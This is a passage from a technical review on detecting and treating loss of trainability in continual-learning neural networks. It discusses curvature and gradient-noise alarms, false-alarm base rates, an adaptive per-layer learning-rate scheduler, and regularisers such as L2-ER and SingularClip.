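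### Training history or current state

Hofmann and Mäder then compared two ways of predicting the probe result. The baseline used 748 measurements of the current network, including ranks, gradient sizes and the effect of one trial update. The other model also used a short summary of the training history, which listed the past tasks and the loss at the start and end of each block of 100 updates. They had required in advance that the history reduce the error by at least 10%. Adding the history instead raised the error from 1.328 to 1.612, the 21.4% increase mentioned earlier.

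The history model probably overfitted because it was fitted to only 24 training histories. A larger recurrent network fitted those histories better than the baseline did but predicted new ones worse. A simpler summary with a stronger penalty on complexity did only 0.9% worse than the baseline.

Hofmann and Mäder calculate that detecting a true gain of 10% would take between 195 and 276 test histories, but they had six. Neither model predicted the probe results precisely. Hofmann and Mäder scaled those results to a standard deviation of 1 on the fitting histories, so an error of 1.328 is larger than the typical spread there. The study therefore gives no evidence that history helps, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

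Their second study forecast a more distant outcome, the final error of a training run. It used 1,560 small networks that learned 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs. After 12 epochs, a compact model of the training history predicted the final error 30.3% better than assuming the validation error would not change. After 24 epochs, the advantage was 20.9%, and after 48 it was only 0.8%, well within the uncertainty. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only while the current state is not enough to predict the outcome, but they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

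An experimenter can compute Hessian rank from any saved copy of a network, but sharpness volatility requires a record of recent training. If a saved network usually contains enough information to predict future learning, volatility is useful only when it adds information that measurements of that network do not provide. These experiments do not settle whether it does, because the recorded history included losses and task descriptions but no sharpness readings. An experimenter could measure volatility from a saved network by training a copy for a few hundred steps and recording its sharpness, but by then the copy's loss would already show how well it was learning.

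The evidence that volatility gives any warning still comes from the plotted curves of Baveja and colleagues. They state that volatility rises before accuracy collapses under L2 weight decay, but this is hard to reconcile with their remark that the curvature signal remained consistent there, unless they meant that the signal kept tracking the failure.

### Forecasts from ordinary training records

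Outside continual learning, researchers have tested forecasts on far more runs. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for 15 epochs each, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation. They counted a run as a failure if its loss diverged or its final accuracy fell below a preset threshold, such as 45% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They held out a fifth of the configurations for a single final test, and each forecast used only records from earlier epochs.

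After five epochs, the forecasting model gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful one more than 99% of the time. Naik and colleagues also found that adding gradient noise and weight growth to ordinary loss and accuracy curves improved the forecasts for every combination of network and dataset. The share of the variance in final accuracy that the forecasts explained rose by 6 percentage points for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, but by less than half a point for a simple network on Fashion-MNIST.

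For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the alarm missed 19 of 289 failures. Most of the missed runs looked reasonable for five epochs, then levelled off just below the threshold or collapsed later. An alarm for lost trainability has to catch such late failures, so the overall score makes the task look easier than it is.

Naik and colleagues trained a model on ResNet runs to predict whether a run would finish in the better half of its group. On CIFAR-10, it ranked pairs of ResNet runs correctly 99.6% of the time, but pairs of runs from a network without convolutional layers only 71.6% of the time. A curvature alarm tuned on one architecture could likewise be less accurate on another.

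These results cannot be applied directly to trainability, because the networks started from random weights and trained on fixed data, and most failures came from bad settings, not from long training. Naik and colleagues also did not measure curvature. Their method could still be used to test a curvature alarm, with thousands of runs, a fixed definition of failure and a comparison with ordinary loss curves. The largest published tests of curvature indicators in continual learning use a few dozen runs.

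### How often an alarm would be right

If failures are rare, even an accurate warning sign can be wrong most of the times it appears. Suppose 5% of runs lose trainability, and the sign appears in 90% of those runs and 10% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it appears in 45 of the 50 that fail and 95 of the 950 that stay healthy. It is therefore right in 45 of 140 cases, or about one in three.

The same alarm gives very different results when failures are more or less common.

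| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Experimenters usually choose settings that make networks fail often, so their alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In the ResNet experiments of Naik and colleagues, 37% of the test runs failed, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many settings close to the boundary between success and failure. About 96% of the alarms were correct, and about 2.4% of healthy runs triggered one. With the same error rates, about 67% of the alarms would be correct if only 5% of runs failed, and 28% if only 1% did. The error rates would probably change too, since runs far from the boundary are easier to classify.

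Repeated checks make false alarms more common. The 10% in the example is the rate for a whole run. If an alarm checked the network at each of 40 task boundaries, and the checks were independent with a 10% false alarm rate each, 98.5% of healthy runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate at 10% per run would require a rate of at most about 0.26% per check. Successive readings of a slowly changing indicator are not independent, so the real requirement is less strict. The false alarm rate per run therefore has to be measured on complete healthy runs, with the alarm checking as often as it would in use.

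## Setting an alarm and acting on it

None of the studies described so far tests a complete alarm procedure, from the first measurement to the repair of a failing network, but several test parts that can be combined into one.

| Step | Suggested practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Loss and gradient size at every update, gradient noise and effective step size every 40 updates, Hessian rank at task boundaries | Wang and colleagues tested single indicators; the combination is untested |
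| Calibrate | Set limits from complete healthy runs | Naik and colleagues tested forecasts on held-out runs, without curvature |
| Wait | Require several readings in a row beyond the limit | Inference |
| Confirm | Train a copy on a probe task for 100 updates, three times | Hofmann and Mäder tested the probe's repeatability, but not its use after an alarm |
| Diagnose | Try each remedy on a separate copy | Inference |
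| Intervene | Apply the remedy that restores learning | Mostly tested as a permanent treatment; the scheduler of Baveja and colleagues responds to measurements |

### What to log and where to set the limits

Gradient size should be the first quantity to monitor, because training computes it anyway and it predicted learning better than Hessian rank in Wang and colleagues' clothing-image test. Gradient noise requires the gradients of single examples. For a batch of 256, computing these takes about as much arithmetic as one ordinary gradient, so a reading every 40 updates adds about 2.5%. The added time will be longer if the program loops over the examples one at a time, as Baveja and colleagues do. Sharpness can take far more computation. If each reading used the 100 or so Hessian-vector products described in Baveja and colleagues' appendix, readings every 40 updates would take five times as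 much computation as the training itself.

The singular values of the weight matrices are also worth logging, because computing them requires no data and could reveal a problem before a new task arrives. On random-label MNIST, Kastner and colleagues found lower average accuracy on tasks that began with a higher ratio of largest to smallest singular value. The data come from 35 successive tasks in each of ten runs, so part of the relationship may exist only because both quantities change over time.

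An experimenter can set the limit just beyond the most extreme reading from N healthy runs. Another healthy run with the same settings then has a 1 in N + 1 chance of crossing it. Nineteen healthy runs give a false alarm rate of 5% per run, while three, the number of seeds Baveja and colleagues used, give 25%. This guarantee no longer holds if the learning rate or batch size changes, so the healthy runs must cover the settings in use.

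A single reading beyond the limit may be a fluctuation. Waiting for five such readings in a row, taken 40 updates apart, delays the alarm by 160 updates, which is less than 1% of a 20,500-update task. The experimenter should apply the same rule to the healthy runs when setting the limit.

Running three probes of 100 updates after an alarm takes 1.5% of the updates in a 20,000-update task, whereas training a fresh network as a control takes a full task's worth. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs and 140 alarms, probing after every alarm would take 42,000 updates, or about two tasks' worth of training, and could prevent many of the 95 unnecessary interventions.

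If the probe confirms the problem, the experimenter can train three more copies, one with a lower learning rate, one with a higher rate and one with Adam's running averages cleared. Such short tests favour remedies that act quickly, so they are not a fair test of a full reset, after which the new network may need thousands of updates to catch up.

### A scheduler that acts on its own readings

Baveja and colleagues' scheduler does without confirmation and makes very small adjustments. Every 40 updates, it does the following for each layer:

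1. It estimates the gradient noise and sharpness volatility, and from them the combined limit on the effective step size.
2. It multiplies the limit by a safety factor of 0.8.
3. If the effective step size is above this reduced limit and also above 0.12, it multiplies the layer's learning rate by 0.99.
4. If the effective step size is far below the reduced limit and training is in its first 30%, it multiplies the learning rate by 1.01.

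In the earlier example, a layer had an effective step size of 3.4 and a limit of 1.28. The scheduler cuts the step size by 1% per decision, so it needs about 120 decisions, or 4,800 updates, to reach the reduced limit of 1.02. That is nearly a quarter of a task, so the scheduler can correct a slow drift but not a sudden change at a task boundary.

The scheduler never cools a layer whose effective step size is below 0.12, even if the layer's limit is lower. The warming rule requires the total number of updates in advance, which is often unknown in continual learning. The paper gives two cooling factors, 0.99 in its list of settings and about 0.999 in its algorithm. At 0.999, the scheduler could lower the learning rate by only 40% over a whole task. Baveja and colleagues report a sharp early drop in the learning rate under L2 weight decay, so they probably used 0.99.

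### Results with three methods

Baveja and colleagues tested the scheduler on their 40 random-label MNIST tasks with three methods meant to preserve trainability. They compared it with ordinary training and a baseline they call "reset-at-task".

With L2 weight decay, accuracy fell to chance under ordinary training but kept improving with the scheduler, which cut the learning rate sharply and then held it far below its initial value of 0.001. A lower constant rate may not be enough, because the L2 network that failed with its rank intact was trained at a constant rate of 0.0001. This is some evidence that the scheduler does more than lower the rate overall.

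**Wasserstein regularisation.** Accuracy declined mildly under ordinary training. With the scheduler it was higher and more stable.

With concatenated ReLU, ordinary training stayed near chance from the start, while accuracy rose from task to task with the scheduler. The ordinary network never learned a task, so its failure was not a loss of trainability. Baveja and colleagues attribute the failure to steps that were too large from the beginning, yet their scheduler raised the learning rate moderately before levelling it off. Their explanation could still be right if the scheduler raised the rate in one layer and lowered it in another.

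The reset baseline is hard to interpret because the paper does not say what is reset. If the baseline reinitialises the weights, its near-chance accuracy with concatenated ReLU means that a new network could not learn the tasks at that learning rate either, and the scheduler corrected a bad setting. If it only clears Adam's averages, its failure makes stale averages a less likely cause but does not test a fresh network. Prakash and colleagues' reset baseline does reinitialise the weights, so the two papers' reset results may not be comparable.

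### Ablations of the scheduler

Baveja and colleagues also tested the two signals separately and report that only the combined limit consistently restored trainability. This is surprising, because at the volatility expected in ordinary training the combined limit is almost the same as the noise limit. The measured volatility may have been much higher than expected, partly because estimates of sharpness fluctuate. Alternatively, the extra cooling may have helped, since the combined limit is never higher than the noise limit and so cools the network at least as much.

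A replay experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenter would record the learning rates from one scheduled run and reuse them in a second run with different random labels, regardless of any measurements in that run. If the second run did as well as the first, the network would need the schedule but not the alarm. Baveja and colleagues note that their step sizes resemble hand-designed decay schedules, so an ordinary decay schedule that restarts at each task would be another useful baseline.

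They also compared their proposed per-layer scheduler with one that controls the whole network. A network-wide average can hide a problem in a small layer. The output layer has 2,570 of the network's 269,322 weights, so if its effective step size were 10 and that of the other layers were 0.5, the average over all weights would be only 0.59.

Baveja and colleagues varied training from 100 to 500 epochs per task (about 8,200 to 41,000 updates) and report that the scheduler maintained trainability on longer tasks. Short tasks should be harder for the scheduler. For example, Kastner and colleagues' random-label MNIST tasks last only 40 updates, which would leave time for a single 1% adjustment.

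### Prevention without an alarm

A treatment that runs all the time needs no alarm threshold and doesn't depend on detecting a failure, but it uses computation and can limit learning in a healthy network.

Prakash and colleagues' method, L2-ER, adds to the loss an L2 penalty on the weights and a term that rewards a high effective rank in each layer's inputs. They tested it on Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet, Incremental CIFAR and Slippery Ant, a reinforcement-learning problem in which the friction under a simulated four-legged robot changes. Networks trained with L2-ER kept their plasticity on all four, while every alternative failed on at least one.

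| Method | Where it lost plasticity |
|---|---|
| L2-ER | None of the four |
| L2 penalty alone | Continual ImageNet |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | Permuted MNIST |
| Continual backpropagation | Incremental CIFAR |
| Spectral regularisation | Incremental CIFAR |
| Effective-rank term alone | All four |
| Ordinary training | All four |

Spectral regularisation also took about twice the training time. L2-ER computes the singular values of a batch of activations. If the batch has fewer examples than the layer has units, halving it cuts this computation to a quarter, and computing the rank term less often reduces it further. Tuning may be the larger burden. Prakash and colleagues ran extensive searches over settings and found that, of the rank term's settings, its learning rate was the most sensitive. They advise tuning the ordinary optimiser first, then the L2 penalty and then this rate.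 A network that learns continually may get only one run, with no opportunity for such searches. Prakash and colleagues have not tested L2-ER on language models.

Lewandowski and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein regulariser, which compares the sorted current weights with the sorted initial weights. If two weights start at 1 and −1 and swap values during training, an ordinary penalty on squared distance from the starting point is 4 + 4 = 8, while the Wasserstein penalty is zero. The weights can therefore move far as long as their overall distribution stays similar. Lewandowski and colleagues report that the regulariser reached lower error in fewer iterations than others. Baveja and colleagues still saw a mild decline with it, so it does not always prevent loss of trainability.

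SingularClip, which Kastner and colleagues published in August 2026, periodically limits the singular values of every weight matrix to the range from 1/c to c. With c = 2, singular values of 6, 1 and 0.01 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the ratio of largest to smallest falls from 600 to 4. They prove that no smaller change to the matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences, brings every singular value into the range. Clipping a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix took 51 milliseconds on one graphics processor, which is negligible if done once per task. A faster approximation took 5 milliseconds but performed worse.

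On five continual-learning benchmarks, with 30 runs each, SingularClip had higher average training accuracy than all six alternatives, including spectral regularisation and periodic resets. Networks that were reset lost little plasticity but did worst on problems too hard to learn within one task, such as random-label CIFAR. Each reset erased what the network had learned, while clipping preserved some of it.

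Resetting and clipping both hurt performance when there was little plasticity loss to treat. Kastner and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents on simulated movement tasks, intervening every 200,000 environment steps. With one training update per step, the untreated agents outperformed both the reset and the clipped ones. With more updates per step, plasticity loss became more common and both treatments did better relative to no intervention. In a task where a humanoid must stand up, agents needed about 400,000 steps to earn any reward, so the agent that was reset every 200,000 steps never earned any. The clipped agent outperformed the untreated one on this task.

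A theoretical result also favours well-timed resets over a permanent L2 penalty. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) analyses the average regret of a single ReLU unit that learns a series of targets chosen by an adversary. Average regret is roughly the excess loss compared with a good reference solution. With gradient descent, it does not shrink to zero, even with L2 regularisation. With an idealised oracle for resets, it shrinks in proportion to ln T / T, where T is the number of steps. A real alarm could only approximate such an oracle, and a network with many units may behave differently.

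### What interventions reveal about cause

An intervention can preserve trainability without working through the indicator it was designed to change. Evidence against a cause can be clearer. Lewandowski and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both found that raising feature rank did not preserve plasticity, so varied features are not enough to preserve it.

Several methods preserve both curvature and plasticity, which supports a link between the two. Lewandowski and colleagues report this for regularisers, and Prakash and colleagues for L2-ER and continual backpropagation. These methods work in different ways, so a shared effect on curvature is a plausible explanation for their success. But they may also share other effects, such as smaller weights or fewer inactive units.

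Kastner and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by applying each half of SingularClip separately. Raising only the small singular values worked about as well as no treatment, which they attribute to weights that kept growing. Lowering only the large ones helped a lot, but less than doing both, so small singular values seem to do some harm even when the large ones are controlled. However, these are singular values of the weight matrices, and the researchers did not test whether the benefit comes from restoring directions in the Hessian.

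Lowering the step size with the scheduler restored learning in the L2 runs, where the curvature signal had stayed steady, which is evidence for a different cause. A network can probably fail in either way, so an experimenter should test remedies on a copy of the network instead of assuming that every alarm has the same cause.

### When training acts on the indicator

An indicator may stop predicting failure once the training procedure controls it. For example, the scheduler keeps each layer's effective step size near or below its limit, so violations become rare whether or not the network is healthy. If the network then fails because its units have become inactive, an alarm based on violations might not go off.

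Regularisation can also raise the indicator without improving learning. An L2 penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights adds 2λ to every Hessian eigenvalue of the penalised loss. Prakash and colleagues describe this shift as one way L2 protects the spectrum. With λ = 0.02, every eigenvalue rises by 0.04, so even a network with a completely flat task loss would have all its eigenvalues above the 0.03 cut-off used for Continual ImageNet and would appear to have full rank. The extra curvature only pulls the weights towards zero, so the alarm should use the Hessian of the task loss alone.

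Any alarm therefore needs at least one check that training does not optimise. The k-step gain on a reserved probe task is suitable, as long as nobody uses it to tune the treatment. The alarm's limits also need recalibrating with the treatment on, since the treatment may change the readings of healthy runs.

### False alarms and missed failures

If 5% of runs fail, the earlier example gives 95 false alarms for every 45 correct ones. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if rescuing a failing run saves more than about twice what an unnecessary intervention wastes. If only 1% fail, the rescue must save more than 11 times what an unnecessary intervention wastes.

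The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A 1% cut in the learning rate does little damage, but repeated cuts add up because the scheduler can reverse them only early in training. Clipping changes what a healthy network has learned, and a reset discards it.

A missed failure does more harm the longer it lasts, because training on every later task is wasted and the damage may become permanent. Saving a copy of the weights and optimiser state at each task boundary, as suggested earlier, limits this loss. For Baveja and colleagues' network, each copy takes about 3 megabytes, and copies for all 40 tasks take about 130. A failure that goes unnoticed for three tasks then wastes only about 61,500 updates. For a model with 7 billion weights, each copy would take 84 gigabytes, so it may be practical to keep only the most recent few.

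An experimenter who has saved copies of the network can wait for confirmation before making drastic changes. A probe is a sensible response to an unconfirmed alarm. A reset makes sense only when the fresh-network control clearly outperforms the old network and milder remedies have failed on the copies.
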